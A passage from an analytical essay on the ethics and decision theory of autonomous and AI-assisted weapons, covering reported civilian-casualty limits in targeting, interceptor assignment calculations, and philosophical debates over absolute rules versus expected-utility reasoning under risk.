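The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, and that the system is a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. According to its statement, analysts must examine each target independently, and officers assess the expected advantage and civilian harm of each strike individually rather than by category. It also said it does not carry out strikes expected to cause excessive civilian harm. The two accounts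 therefore differ partly on whether the fixed limits existed in the form the officers described.

If they did, the rate of exchange was even higher than the limits suggest. The officers said that about one in ten people Lavender marked were not militants. At that error rate, 100 strikes on junior suspects that each killed 20 bystanders would kill 90 militants, 10 misidentified people and 2,000 bystanders, or about 22 civilians for each militant. This is the most that a limit of 20 bystanders per strike would allow, not an estimate of what happened.

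*Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief that defends Israeli targeting, argues that killing an enemy commander can justify more civilian deaths than killing an average fighter because it weakens the enemy's whole organisation. That is a good reason for the limit on civilian deaths to rise with the target's importance. It is also a reason against a high limit for junior fighters, since killing one of them weakens the organisation much less.

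How an army uses a limit on civilian deaths matters as much as how high the limit is. If officers first judge whether a strike's civilian harm would be excessive and then also apply a limit of 20 deaths, the limit can only prevent attacks. If they automatically approve any strike below 20, the limit replaces their judgement, and 19 civilians may die for a target that hardly matters. Automatic approval is more tempting when there are thousands of targets and little time, and a simple program would work this way unless its designers added another check.

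A limit also treats every number below it alike. Suppose a junior militant sleeps in a building with 18 relatives and walks alone to a field each morning. A limit of 20 would permit a strike in either place. An expected-utility calculation that gave any weight to civilian lives would rank the field higher, unless waiting made the militant much more likely to escape. The legal duty to take precautions also supports choosing the field. In this respect, a weapon that calculated expected utility would protect civilians better than one that only checked a limit, even if both used the same disputed rate of exchange.

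## Choosing among several threats with few interceptors

The calculations so far have mostly concerned one target at a time. An air defence crew may have fifteen interceptors to use against twenty drones and missiles, so every interceptor they fire at one threat leaves fewer for the rest. Researchers have worked on this problem since the 1950s, and their standard method is an expected-utility calculation with explicit values. Fielded systems may work differently, but descriptions of them are rarely public, as Truter notes in *Development and Demonstration of a Performance Evaluation Framework* (2016).

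### Ranking the threats

In the first stage, threat evaluation, software or an operator estimates how dangerous each approaching object is. In the second, weapon assignment, the defenders decide which interceptors to fire at which threats.

Roux and van Vuuren (2007) explain in *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support* that defenders usually judge a threat by its capability and its intent. Capability is an aircraft's ability to do damage, which depends on its weapons, its distance and how many others are flying with it. Evidence of intent includes the aircraft's speed, heading and altitude, and whether it has switched on the radar that guides its weapons. Intent is much harder to judge, because an aircraft descending towards an air base may be attacking it or, like the British Tornado in 2003, coming in to land.

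Threat evaluation gives each object a number, the threat value, which can combine the probability of damage with its severity. A missile that will certainly do 10 units of damage and a missile with a 10% chance of doing 100 units both have an expected damage of 10, so an operator who sees only that number cannot tell them apart.

### The textbook objective

The assignment stage uses the threat values as weights. Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, give the usual objective, which is to minimise

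Expected loss = Σ V(*j*) × S(*j*), summed over all threats *j*

V(*j*) is the value of threat *j*, and S(*j*) is the probability that it survives every interceptor fired at it. If each interceptor stops a threat with probability *p*, the threat survives one interceptor with probability 1 − *p* and two with probability (1 − *p*)². Minimising the sum of V(*j*)S(*j*) over all threats is the same as maximising expected utility, with each loss counted as negative utility.

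Multiplying the survival probabilities assumes that interceptors fail independently. If one decoy can fool two interceptors of the same type, firing the second one helps less than the formula implies.

### Two threats and two interceptors

Suppose a cruise missile is heading for a power station and a drone is heading for a fuel depot. The defenders have two identical interceptors and must fire both at once. They value stopping the missile at 10 and stopping the drone at 6. A single interceptor stops the missile with probability 0.6 or the drone with probability 0.8. The numbers are invented.

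| Assignment | Expected loss | Expected loss if the missile is worth 30 |
|---|---|---|
| One interceptor at each | (10 × 0.4) + (6 × 0.2) = 5.2 | 13.2 |
| Both at the missile | (10 × 0.16) + 6 = 7.6 | 10.8 |
| Both at the drone | 10 + (6 × 0.04) = 10.24 | 30.24 |

With the original values, the defenders should fire one interceptor at each threat. If someone points out that a hospital depends on the power station and raises the missile's value to 30, the defenders should fire both interceptors at the missile and let the drone through.

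The best choice changes when the missile is worth 20. Firing a second interceptor at the missile lowers its chance of survival from 40% to 16%, which saves 24% of 20, or 4.8. Firing that interceptor at the drone instead saves 80% of 6, which is also 4.8.

Changing some of the probabilities can also change the choice. With the missile's value at 10, the defenders should fire both interceptors at it if one interceptor's chance of stopping the drone is below 0.4. No change in the chance of stopping the missile would make firing both at it the better choice, because a second interceptor can never save more than a quarter of the missile's value, or 2.5. Test firings can improve the probability estimates of 0.6 and 0.8, but not the judgment of whether a power station is worth 10 or 30.

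If all the threats have the same value and all the interceptors are alike, the values don't affect which assignment is best. Hong (2026), in *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats*, proved that in this case spreading the interceptors as evenly as possible minimises the average number of threats that get through. In one of Hong's examples, defenders fire 21 interceptors at 10 threats, each interceptor with an 80% chance of success. On average, 0.37 threats get through with an even spread, compared with 1.74 when the interceptors are assigned at random.

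### Why systems have used simple rules

Checking every possible assignment of interceptors to threats soon becomes impossible as their numbers grow. Two different interceptors and two threats allow four assignments, but twenty of each allow about 10²⁶. A computer that checked a billion assignments a second would need more than three billion years to check them all.

The defenders cannot find the best assignment of interceptors to threats by considering each interceptor separately, because the benefit of firing one at a threat depends on what else they fire at it. Computer scientists have proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means roughly that nobody knows a method guaranteed to solve every large case quickly.

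Older air defence systems tend to use simple priority rules. *Optimizing Threat Response in Integrated Air and Missile Defence* (Starý, Marek and Bilinová, 2026) describes a typical one, in which the system takes the closest threat first and assigns it the first available interceptor that can reach it in time. Such a rule needs little computing power, and a crew can easily predict what the system will do.

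Roux and van Vuuren distinguish between assigning weapons threat by threat, in order of priority, and optimising over all the threats together. Choosing the best interceptor for each threat in turn sounds sensible but can go badly wrong. Suppose a missile and a drone are each worth 10, the missile has priority, and the defenders have one interceptor of each of two types:

| | Chance of stopping the missile | Chance of stopping the drone |
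|---|---|---|
| Long-range interceptor | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Short-range interceptor | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The rule assigns the long-range interceptor to the missile because 0.9 is higher than 0.8. That leaves the short-range one for the drone, which it will probably miss, so the expected loss is 1 + 9 = 10. Swapping the two interceptors reduces the expected loss to 2 + 2 = 4.

### What optimising adds

Computing time is now a much weaker reason for using simple rules. In 2004, Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues could find the best assignment for up to 80 weapons and 80 targets (*Exact and Heuristic Methods for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*). In 2025, Bertsimas and Paskov handled 10,000 of each on a laptop (*Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*). Their program starts with a few promising combinations of weapons for each target and adds others only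 if they could improve the overall result.

Pytlak and colleagues tested the same approach on a desktop computer. Solving the problem took about half a second with 400 weapons and 400 threats, and about three minutes with 10,000 of each. But 7,500 weapons against 5,000 threats took almost 20 minutes, so the time depends on the ratio of weapons to threats as well as the size of the problem. The problem is NP-complete, but these results suggest that the cases defenders are likely to meet are manageable.

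A faster solution is useful only if it reduces the damage, and there is less evidence that it does. Starý and colleagues simulated attacks by 20 threats, from small drones to a ballistic missile, against 15 defensive weapons. They compared the closest-first rule with a method that scores each pairing of weapon and threat by the chance of interception, the time available and the cost. With balanced weights, the expected number of threats destroyed rose from 5.91 under the closest-first rule to 6.54 under the scoring method (10.7%).

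That count gives a small drone and a ballistic missile equal weight, so destroying more threats does not necessarily mean less damage. The scores also omit the value of each threat's target, which Starý and colleagues leave to future work. They used generic figures and call the study a proof of concept. Their closest-first rule was fairly easy to beat because it assigned the first usable weapon instead of the most suitable one.

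Pytlak and colleagues weighted threats by value and studied how much defenders gain by checking results between salvos. With 400 weapons and 400 threats, firing everything at once left surviving threats worth about 2,460 on average. Firing in three rounds, with a check after each, reduced this to about 1,300. About 40 threats survived either way, so the benefit came from the survivors being less valuable. With 20 weapons against 80 threats, checking made almost no difference because there were always untouched threats left to fire at.

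The checks in this simulation were always correct, no new threats arrived, and surviving threats stayed within reach for all three rounds. Against a real missile, a defender may have time for only one shot, and smoke or debris may make it hard to tell whether that shot succeeded.

The textbook objective also gives no reason to save an interceptor for a later attack. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Norkin, 2026) includes a version that adds the cost of each interceptor to the loss. In the example with values of 10 and 6, suppose each interceptor costs 5 in the same units. The defenders should then fire one at the missile, saving 6, and keep the other, because firing it would save at most 4.8.

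During a shortage, using an interceptor can mean losing far more than its price, because it can no longer prevent damage later. The war with Iran and years of neglect have greatly reduced American stocks of key missiles, according to Tucker's *US doesn’t have enough interceptors for war with China* (2026). The Yeshiva World's *MUNITIONS RUNNING LOW*, citing NBC News, reports that American commanders have deliberately let through some Iranian missiles and drones that were off course or unlikely to hit American forces.

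Norkin also describes a version that limits a particular threat's chance of survival. If the missile's chance of survival must not exceed 20%, the defenders have to fire both interceptors at it, even when it is worth only 10. The expected loss then rises from 5.2 to 7.6. A government might accept that increase to protect a nuclear plant if it distrusted any single estimate of the harm.

### Why missile defence is an easier moral case

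A missile has no crew, cannot surrender, and has no civilian status to lose or regain. A system that defends against missiles therefore avoids many of the judgements that make attacks on people difficult.

Mistakes are usually less serious too. In July 2026 an interceptor launched by mistake in response to the Israeli army's own artillery fire, according to Israel National News (2026). Such an error may waste only the interceptor. If a wasted interceptor counts as a loss of 1 and stopping a real rocket prevents a loss of 49, the system should fire when the probability that the target is a real rocket exceeds 1 / (49 + 1), or 2%. The thresholds in earlier examples that involved civilians were near 90%. A system that shoots at rockets can therefore act on much weaker evidence without giving less weight to human life.

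Missiles may arrive too fast for a crew to approve every shot, and Roux and van Vuuren report that navies often run these systems fully automatically when missiles are the main threat. Truter reports that on land, the software typically suggests assignments to a human operator.

The values are also easier to defend, because they mostly measure the harm that interception would prevent. A defender with too few interceptors has to decide whom to protect, whereas an attack on a militant in an apartment block requires somebody to decide how many neighbours' deaths the militant's death would justify. Many philosophers think that failing to save people is easier to justify than killing them.

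Deciding whom to protect is still a serious choice. Pytlak and colleagues observe that when interceptors are scarce, the solver assigns them to the threats given the highest values and leaves the others unengaged. If a defence ministry values an air base at 30 and a village at 6, the village may go undefended in every raid, and its residents could reasonably ask who chose those values.

### Civil aircraft and falling debris

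The moral case is harder when the target may be carrying people. Roux and van Vuuren count aircraft labelled "unknown" as threats, along with hostile ones. But the textbook objective includes only the damage done by threats that survive, not the harm of shooting down the wrong aircraft, so by that measure firing another interceptor can never make the result worse.

Suppose the missile in the worked example is instead an unidentified aircraft. It has a 5% chance of being an attacker that would kill 200 people, and is otherwise an airliner with 200 people on board. Its expected damage is 5% of 200, or 10 deaths, the same as the missile's. If the drone's value of 6 also stands for expected deaths, firing one interceptor at each is still the best choice under the textbook objective, with an expected loss of 5.2. But that objective leaves out the 57% chance (0.95 × 0.6) that firing at the aircraft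 destroys an airliner, which adds 114 expected deaths. With those deaths included, the best choice is to fire both interceptors at the drone.

Designers could add this harm to the objective, or keep an aircraft off the list of threats until the evidence passes a separate firing threshold. Either way, the defence depends on identification, which the Vincennes and Patriot cases show can fail badly.

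Debris is a problem even when the target is certainly a missile. Iron Dome's interceptors destroy rockets by exploding close to them, and the falling debris can still cause considerable damage, according to DW's *How Israel's air defense system works*. Intercepting a rocket over a suburb could therefore do more harm than letting it land in an empty field. CSIS's *Iron Dome (Israel)* explains that the system can distinguish rockets that threaten populated areas from those that will fall harmlessly in open terrain. It leaves the harmless ones alone to conserve interceptors, but doing so also avoids the debris.

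The debris may also fall on people whom the missile would have missed. If a missile would kill ten people in a town, and debris from intercepting it over a village would kill one villager, expected utility favours interception. But the villager would have been safe if the defenders had not fired. Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines attacks to include acts of violence against the enemy in defence as well as offence, so defenders cannot assume they are exempt from the proportionality rule. One expected death is unlikely to be excessive if interception would save ten people. If it would kill four to save five, the defenders would face much the same judgement as a commander planning an airstrike.

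## Why rules without exceptions struggle with risk

In most of the calculations so far, a large enough military gain can justify almost any chance of killing a civilian. Many people find this unacceptable and would rather give the weapon a rule without exceptions, such as "never kill a civilian". Philosophers call a moral theory absolutist if it forbids some kinds of act whatever the consequences. An absolutist rule is easy to apply when an attacker knows who will die, but an autonomous weapon can only estimate the probability that a strike will kill a civilian.

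### If any risk counts

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three ways to apply a rule without exceptions under uncertainty. The rule could forbid every act with any chance of breaking it, only acts certain to break it, or acts whose chance of breaking it exceeds some limit.

If any chance of killing a civilian counts as breaking the rule, the rule forbids almost every attack. Even a warship far out at sea might have a captured fisherman on board. A pacifist would welcome that result, but the rule would also stop armies from driving supply lorries, because any lorry might run over a child. Huemer gives the example of a rule against ever breaking a promise. Almost anything a person does might break a promise they have forgotten, so that rule would forbid nearly everything.

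If a rule against killing civilians forbids only attacks that are certain to kill them, it forbids almost nothing. A commander could bomb an apartment block at night without breaking the rule, because everyone who lives there might have gone out.

Engineers might try to build the rule into an expected-utility calculation by giving a civilian's death a utility of minus infinity. Suppose an attack has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a civilian and otherwise gains 10:

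EU(attack) = (0.999999 × 10) + (0.000001 × −∞) = −∞

If killing a civilian has a utility of −∞, any attack with a nonzero chance of killing one has an expected utility of −∞, however large its finite gains. An attack that is certain to kill a civilian has the same expected utility, so the calculation ranks the two equally. If a drone's engine fails and it must crash into either a barn with a 1% chance of being occupied or a house with an 80% chance, the program has no reason to choose the barn. *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* (Tarsney, 2018) describes a further difficulty with one published model, in which fulfilling an absolute duty has a utility of +∞. Most options then have some chance of +∞ and some chance of −∞, so their expected utility is undefined.

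Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* describes a way to avoid infinities by keeping two separate scores. A program using this method to control a weapon would first look for the option with the lowest expected number of wrongful killings, and would compare benefits only to break ties. It would crash the drone into the barn. But it would refuse to destroy a rocket launcher that was about to hit a city if firing added a one-in-a-billion chance of killing a civilian. Lee-Stronach acknowledges how strict this is, and defends it with Immanuel Kant's idea that good results have moral worth only if the act that produces them respects other people.

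Another option is to ignore very small risks. Barrington's *Deontological decision theory* (2022) notes that absolutist theories can then give enough guidance. Lazar's *Duty and Doubt* objects that the result depends on how the possibilities are divided up. Suppose a weapon is programmed to ignore every possibility with a probability below 2%. It would take account of a 3% chance that a vehicle is civilian, but if its designers split that into 1% chances of a school bus, an ambulance and a farm lorry, it would ignore all three.

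### Ten attacks that each pass the test

The remaining version of the rule sets a limit on risk. Suppose the rule forbids any attack, whatever the gain, unless the target is at least 95% likely to be lawful. A commander is considering ten attacks, each on a different target that is 96% likely to be lawful, so the rule allows each one. If the errors are independent, the probability that all ten targets are lawful is 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%, which leaves about a 34% chance of at least one wrongful killing. If the commander launches all ten attacks with a single order, that order carries nearly seven times the permitted 5% risk, so the rule seems to forbid the attacks together even though it allows each one separately.

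Jackson and Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) raised this problem with an example about skiers, which Tarsney retells. Two skiers are heading down different slopes, and each is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save each group is to shoot the skier above it. The moral theory allows killing a skier who is doing this deliberately, but absolutely forbids killing one who is unaware of the danger. If each skier is 96% likely to be acting deliberately, a 95% limit allows either shot, but it forbids shooting both because the probability that both are acting deliberately is only 92%. A very good marksman might kill both with one bullet, which seems to be a single act that the limit forbids.

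Some acts are permissible separately but wrong together. In Huemer's example, a bomb-disposal officer can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red or the blue wire, but cutting both sets it off. The ten attacks are different because none affects the others. If each is permissible whether or not the others go ahead, it is hard to see why carrying out all ten should be wrong.

Expected utility avoids this problem. If ten unconnected attacks each have a higher expected utility than holding fire, then so does carrying out all ten, provided the gains and losses simply add up. But expected utility would also permit an attack that was certain to kill a civilian if the gain were large enough, which the absolutist wanted to rule out.

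A limit that allows a 4% risk of wrongly killing a civilian in each attack also allows a 34% risk over ten attacks. Over 1,000 such attacks, the army should expect about 40 wrongful killings. A rule that permits this governs how careful to be before each attack and is no longer "never kill a civilian".

### Limits on whole campaigns

An absolutist could apply the limit to the whole series of attacks. Keeping the total risk at 5% over ten attacks would require each target to be about 99.5% likely to be lawful. Over 1,000 attacks, each target would have to be about 99.995% likely to be lawful, a level of certainty few sensors could support.

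Huemer shows that a limit on the total risk of punishing innocent people would forbid almost any criminal justice system in a large country. Suppose the highest permitted risk is 5%, and courts convict only if the chance of innocence is a thousandth of that, or 0.005%. After a million convictions at that level of risk, they would still have punished about 50 innocent people.

It is also unclear whose acts should count towards the total. If everyone's acts count, an attack by one unit yesterday could make an otherwise identical attack by another unit wrong today. If only the agent's own acts count, two commanders with the same evidence about the same target would need different levels of certainty if one had previously ordered more attacks. With autonomous weapons, somebody would also have to decide whether to keep the total for each drone, each commander or the whole army.

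### Limits on the risk to each person

*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) argues that a limit on risk need not lead to these dilemmas if it is based on what each individual is entitled to object to. In the ten attacks, each targeted person has a 4% chance of being a civilian whom the weapon wrongly kills. Nobody bears the combined 34% risk, so nobody can object to it on his or her own behalf. The commander may therefore carry out all ten attacks.

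Aboodi and colleagues accept that this reply works only for rules that protect individuals. It would not help someone who thinks the total number of wrongful deaths matters in itself. It also leaves a smaller version of the problem. If a commander orders two strikes on the same suspect on different days, and each has an independent 4% chance of violating that person's rights, the combined risk is nearly 8%.

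Huemer has a stronger objection. Suppose the limit is a 10% risk to any one innocent person, and a soldier can end a just war with any of three tactics, each of which would save many times more lives than it took.

| Tactic | Greatest risk to one innocent person | Expected innocent deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being a non-combatant | 10.1% | 0.1 |
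| Bomb a building with 500 people inside, with a 10% chance that all are non-combatants | 10% | 50 |
| Have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million non-combatants | 10% | 1,000,000 |

The limit forbids only the first tactic, which is plainly the least bad.

A defender could answer that the risk should be measured after the computer has chosen a city, when everyone there faces certain death. This matters for autonomous weapons because they also choose their targets after launch. Suppose a drone is likely to kill two civilians by mistake in a town of 20,000. Before launch, each resident faces a risk of one in 10,000, which is below almost any limit. Once the drone selects a man who is 40% likely to be a civilian, his risk is far above the limit. A rule that measures risk only at launch would hardly protect him, so the limit has to apply again when the weapon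 selects a target.

### Where a limit could come from

*Moral Absolutism Defended* (Hawley 2008) also argues for a version of the threshold view, according to Tarsney. This view replaces the simple rule "never kill an innocent person" with "never take more than a certain risk of killing one", and somebody has to choose the number. Critics ask why an act should be entirely permissible at a 27% risk and strictly forbidden at 28%.

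Tarsney tries to derive a limit instead of choosing one. The derivation uses stochastic dominance, a way to compare gambles without multiplying values by probabilities. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach at least one. For instance, a ticket that pays $2 if a coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads. Both have a 50% chance of paying at least $1, but only the first can pay $2.

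Tarsney's ranking, applied to a weapon, puts sparing a civilian first because it fulfils an absolute duty, followed by destroying a lawful target, letting one escape, and killing a civilian. If the object is at least 50% likely to be a civilian, holding fire dominates because, for each outcome in the ranking, it is at least as likely as attacking to produce that outcome or a better one. Below 50%, attacking is more likely to produce one of the two best outcomes, and neither option dominates.

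A 50% limit is very permissive. Tarsney admits that a judge should not ignore a 49% chance that a defendant is innocent, and presents 50% as a minimum standard to which absolutists may add stricter rules. The limit resembles Haque's requirement of a reasonable belief that the target is lawful. The method also sets the same limit for killing an innocent person as for telling a white lie.

To deal with accumulating risk, Tarsney proposes that absolutists judge each choice separately and never calculate the risk of a whole series. Killing both skiers with one bullet then counts as two choices, as long as the marksman could have shot either one alone. Tarsney accepts the odd consequence that a commander who could launch ten drones separately may launch them all with one order, while a commander whose launcher can only fire all ten at once may not, even though the targets and risks are the same.

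Tarsney also explains why absolutists are likely to face some odd consequence, whichever reply they prefer. Suppose one person may take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. Then presumably a thousand people may each do the same, and so may one person on a thousand occasions, or all at once by pressing a thousand buttons or one master button. The chance of killing at least one innocent person is then about 99.996%, and the expected number of innocent deaths is ten. Pressing a button that will kill exactly ten innocent people seems a small further step, and pressing it knowing their names seems another. But that means killing ten innocent people for certain to save 10,000, which absolutism forbids.

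An army with a thousand drones and a 1% error rate has such a master button. Its commanders won't know who the ten civilians are, but it is hard to see why their ignorance should make the launch acceptable. An absolutist has to say which step in the series is wrong, and Tarsney thinks the least implausible choice is the step that replaces the thousand separate buttons with the master button.

### Duties inside the calculation

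Other philosophers build duties into the expected-utility calculation. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, argue that absolutism can answer its critics with orthodox expected utility theory. Lee-Stronach explains one way to do this in *Morality, Uncertainty*, which is to cap the value of good results when they come from an act that wrongs someone. Suppose a wrongful killing counts as −100, and the benefits of an attack that risks one can never count for more than 5. No benefit can then justify a risk above 5%, even though the killing has a finite negative value.

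Whether the ten attacks are allowed depends on what the cap covers. Each has an expected loss of 4, for a total of 40. If each attack has its own cap, the total benefit can reach 50, so all ten may go ahead. If one cap covers them all, the benefit counted stops at 5 and the set is not allowed. The program would then reject a second attack because the army's first had already used up almost all the benefit that can count. Lee-Stronach concedes that a cap needs justifying, since it is unclear why helping one person should count for less because an act also helps others.

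Lazar goes further and gives up absolute rules. Lazar's theory compares reasons by strength and weights them by probability, as standard decision theory does, but it gives an agent's own wrongful killings more weight than deaths the agent fails to prevent. If a killing counts five times as much, the agent may not kill one innocent person to save three, but may do so to save six. *In dubious battle* (Lazar, 2018) concludes that a threshold modelled on "beyond a reasonable doubt" faces insurmountable obstacles as a standard for killing, and that decision theory is more promising.

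Lazar also holds that a wrongful killing is worse if the killer thought it more likely that the victim was innocent, because taking a bigger risk with someone's life shows more disrespect. This can raise the firing threshold a lot. Suppose destroying a lawful target gains 100 and killing a civilian loses 100, so the ordinary threshold is 50%. If the loss doubles when the chance of innocence is 25%, triples when it is 50%, and increases steadily in between, the threshold becomes 69%.

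The theory drops the requirement to always choose the option with the highest expected value, because people may refuse to do the best thing if it demands too great a sacrifice. For example, a soldier does not have to throw himself on a grenade. An unmanned weapon has no life to protect, so this exemption would matter only for the people who use it.

Tarsney objects that this approach abandons most of what made duty-based ethics distinctive, since a large enough gain can outweigh any duty. Huemer sees that as an advantage and doubts there is evidence that duties are absolute rather than very weighty. Lazar concedes that the theory doesn't yet explain how to judge a sequence of choices that may seem acceptable individually but not together. He still thinks developing it is urgent, because engineers already build machines on decision theory and will otherwise produce AI agents that choose solely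 by consequences.

### Rules about aims and rules about outcomes

"Never kill a civilian" is a rule about outcomes, while the legal duty of distinction is about aims, so the two often give different results.

| Case | "Never kill a civilian" | "Never direct an attack at civilians" |
|---|---|---|
| A strike on a tank kills a farmer whom nobody had seen | Broken | Kept |
| A commander shells a market to frighten the government, but the market is empty | Kept | Broken |
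| A drone mistakes a school bus for a tank and destroys it | Broken | Depends on how much doubt there was |

An army can obey the rule against deliberately attacking civilians without exception and still fight, because the separate test of proportionality covers unintended harm. Commanders can also be far more certain about what they are trying to attack than about who will die.

Huemer concludes that a rule about aims does not solve the problem of risk. A pilot who bombs a city to terrify the enemy into surrendering could argue that the aim was to harm the inhabitants, not to harm innocent people, since the plan would have worked equally well if they had all been soldiers. To reject this excuse, the rule has to forbid deliberately harming people whom the attacker has good reason to believe innocent. The attacker then needs to know whether the rule applies at any probability of innocence,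 only at certainty, or above some limit, which is the same choice that the problem of risk posed originally.

Risk makes the rule hard to apply to people whom a weapon mistakes for a target, but not to people near a target. A farmer near a targeted tank raises no difficulty, because nobody aimed at the farmer. If a drone aims at a bus that it has mistaken for a target, whether its commander broke the rule depends on how much doubt the commander was willing to accept.

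Software has no intentions in the ordinary sense, so the relevant intentions are those of the people who write the target profile and launch the weapon. A reviewer can check that "school bus" is not on the list of targets. It is harder to judge a profile such as "men who use a telephone near the road", which does not mention civilians but would match many of them.

### Whether anyone can write the rules down

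A program also needs rules that it can apply. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that it may be impossible to reduce all of morality to universal rules that a person without moral understanding could apply correctly in every situation. For example, to apply the rule against attacking wounded soldiers who have stopped fighting, someone has to judge whether a man crawling towards a rifle has stopped. A further rule for crawling men would need judgement too.

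The argument is strongest against a weapon that is supposed to make every moral decision a soldier might face. A weapon that attacks only ships inside a marked area needs far fewer rules. Engineers could train programs on examples instead of writing rules, but they would again need agreed answers, as with proportionality.

*LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2022) makes a more practical case, identifying three difficulties in following the laws of war. One is that legal rules differ greatly in kind. They range from rules as concrete as a computer command to ones as general as a duty to treat people with respect, and some require an action while others only permit it.

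Another difficulty is vague language. Additional Protocol I requires forces at sea or in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. This rule could be very restrictive or restrict almost nothing, depending on how high a standard "reasonable" sets. That standard depends on social norms, which vary between communities.

The third difficulty is that rules affect one another, so a machine may have to consider much of the law to apply one part of it. Schieman doesn't claim that any of this is impossible, and leaves the question to AI research. The article quotes a colleague's remark that machines "aren't even stupid", which looks dated now that language models can discuss in detail what "reasonable" means. Even if a model can describe several defensible standards, somebody must still decide which one the weapon has to meet.

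Mathematics sets another limit. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, imagine a robot guarding an engineer who has written control software for a railway switch. If the software could ever send a train towards workers on the track, the robot should keep the engineer in custody. Otherwise it should let her go. The robot has the full code, and one choice is clearly right. Yet no algorithm can always find it, because checking every possible program would require solving the halting problem, which Alan Turing's work showed to be impossible. (The halting problem is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will ever stop.)

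The result rules out a perfect checker for all software, but a checker can still be right about many programs. An army could require suppliers to write weapon software in a restricted form that can be checked completely, and reject anything else. This would exclude some harmless programs, but that is usually a minor drawback.

### The case for machines bound to rules

In *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* (2016), MacIntosh argues that the rule of law favours machines. Law is supposed to apply the same principles to everyone, but the people who enforce it are biased, weak-willed and easily tired. Programmers can write rules at leisure, with colleagues, legislators and interest groups checking their work, and the machine can apply those rules under pressure. Arkin, as Schieman explains, makes the related argument that because soldiers often break the laws of war, a machine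 need only obey them more reliably than soldiers do.

MacIntosh imagines a foreign government that wants to help one side in a civil war but fears that its allies would carry out revenge massacres with any weapons it sent. Autonomous weapons programmed by the foreign government might win the war without the massacres. This could well spare lives, but it would replace the allies' partiality with the foreign government's, and the losing side may not see that as impartial justice.

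MacIntosh also answers part of the worry about codification by pointing out that nobody has to master all of morality. Legislators write laws, judges interpret them and police officers make arrests, and a machine would need to understand only enough for its own role. MacIntosh thinks the higher functions of law are easier to automate than perception. A program can calculate a tax bill more easily than it can recognise a signature on a cheque. Similarly, a programmer can write "do not fire at civilians" in one line, but the weapon still has to recognise a civilian.

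How much of this succeeds depends on what law is. MacIntosh distinguishes a "rote" conception, in which law is a set of clear rules applied literally, from a "deliberation" conception, in which people argue about what ambiguous rules mean and when they apply. Machines fit the rote conception much better. But MacIntosh concedes that even under the rote conception, knowing what law is includes knowing that one should sometimes break it. A machine that can never break a rule lacks that knowledge, but giving it the ability to do so means it may also break rules its commanders were relying on.

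### Why firm rules may still be worth having

Predictability is a good reason to keep some rules without exceptions, even if they are not moral truths. If a weapon never attacks inside a marked hospital zone, doctors know where they can work and commanders know what the weapon will do there. Under an expected-utility calculation, the zone might lose its protection if somebody raised the value assigned to a target inside it. The benefit is greatest when the rule concerns something the weapon can measure well, such as its position, and designers can build such rules into the software as constraints. A rule that depends on telling fighters from farmers is only as predictable as the classifier that distinguishes them.

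Firm rules also protect against self-serving estimates. A commander who wants to destroy a target may sincerely overestimate its importance or underestimate the number of people nearby. Suppose that commanders make 100 exceptions to a rule because their calculations favour an attack. They are right in 20 cases, which gain 50 units of utility each, and have fooled themselves in the other 80, which lose 20 each. The exceptions gain 1,000 and lose 1,600, so forbidding them all has the higher expected utility. If each justified exception gained 100 instead, allowing the exceptions would produce a net gain of 400. Even someone who cares only about consequences can therefore support an exceptionless rule, as long as people are bad enough at recognising justified exceptions.

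A commander can still evade a firm rule by misrepresenting the facts it applies to. If the rule protects civilians absolutely, calling a suspect a fighter removes the protection. "No attacks within 500 feet of a school" is harder to evade than "no attacks on civilians" because other people can check the distance.

Finally, many people support firm rules out of respect for persons. An expected-utility calculation can justify killing an innocent person if the target is valuable enough. Under a rule against aiming at civilians, no military gain can make any of them a target. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think respect also requires whoever kills to act for the right reasons, and compare an autonomous weapon to a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war but is unmoved by the harm he causes. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, replies that self-driving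 cars also make life-and-death decisions without moral reasons, so the objection would apply to them too. The comparison is imperfect because cars are not built to kill people. A commander can still show respect by refusing to launch a weapon without firm limits, even if the weapon itself cannot act for moral reasons.

The people in the path of the avalanche are also owed respect, which gives them a claim to protection. If a rule forbids shooting a skier who is 94% likely to be attacking them, ten people will probably die because of a 6% chance that the skier is innocent. They might reasonably ask why they get less respect than the skier under this rule. An absolutist can answer that killing is worse than failing to save, but that does not explain why the limit should be 95% rather than 90%.

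## Designs that calculate only within fixed limits

Firm rules may still leave a weapon with several permitted options, such as different munitions or directions of attack, so many designers combine rules with calculation. The weapon first discards every action that breaks a hard constraint, which is a condition an action must meet before its expected utility is considered. It then chooses the remaining action with the highest expected utility. Holding fire rarely breaks a constraint, so the weapon nearly always has at least one option left.

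### Constraints and penalties

With hard constraints, the weapon chooses the action *a* that has

the highest EU(*a*), subject to g(*a*) ≤ L for every constraint

Here g(*a*) is something the designer wants to limit, such as the chance of damaging a hospital, and L is the limit. A designer can instead use a penalty, so that the weapon chooses the action with

the highest EU(*a*) − c × g(*a*)

The number c is the utility that the weapon must gain to justify each extra unit of g.

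Suppose an enemy convoy has stopped near a hospital. The numbers are invented.

| | Expected military gain | Chance of damaging the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Large bomb | 90 | 10% |
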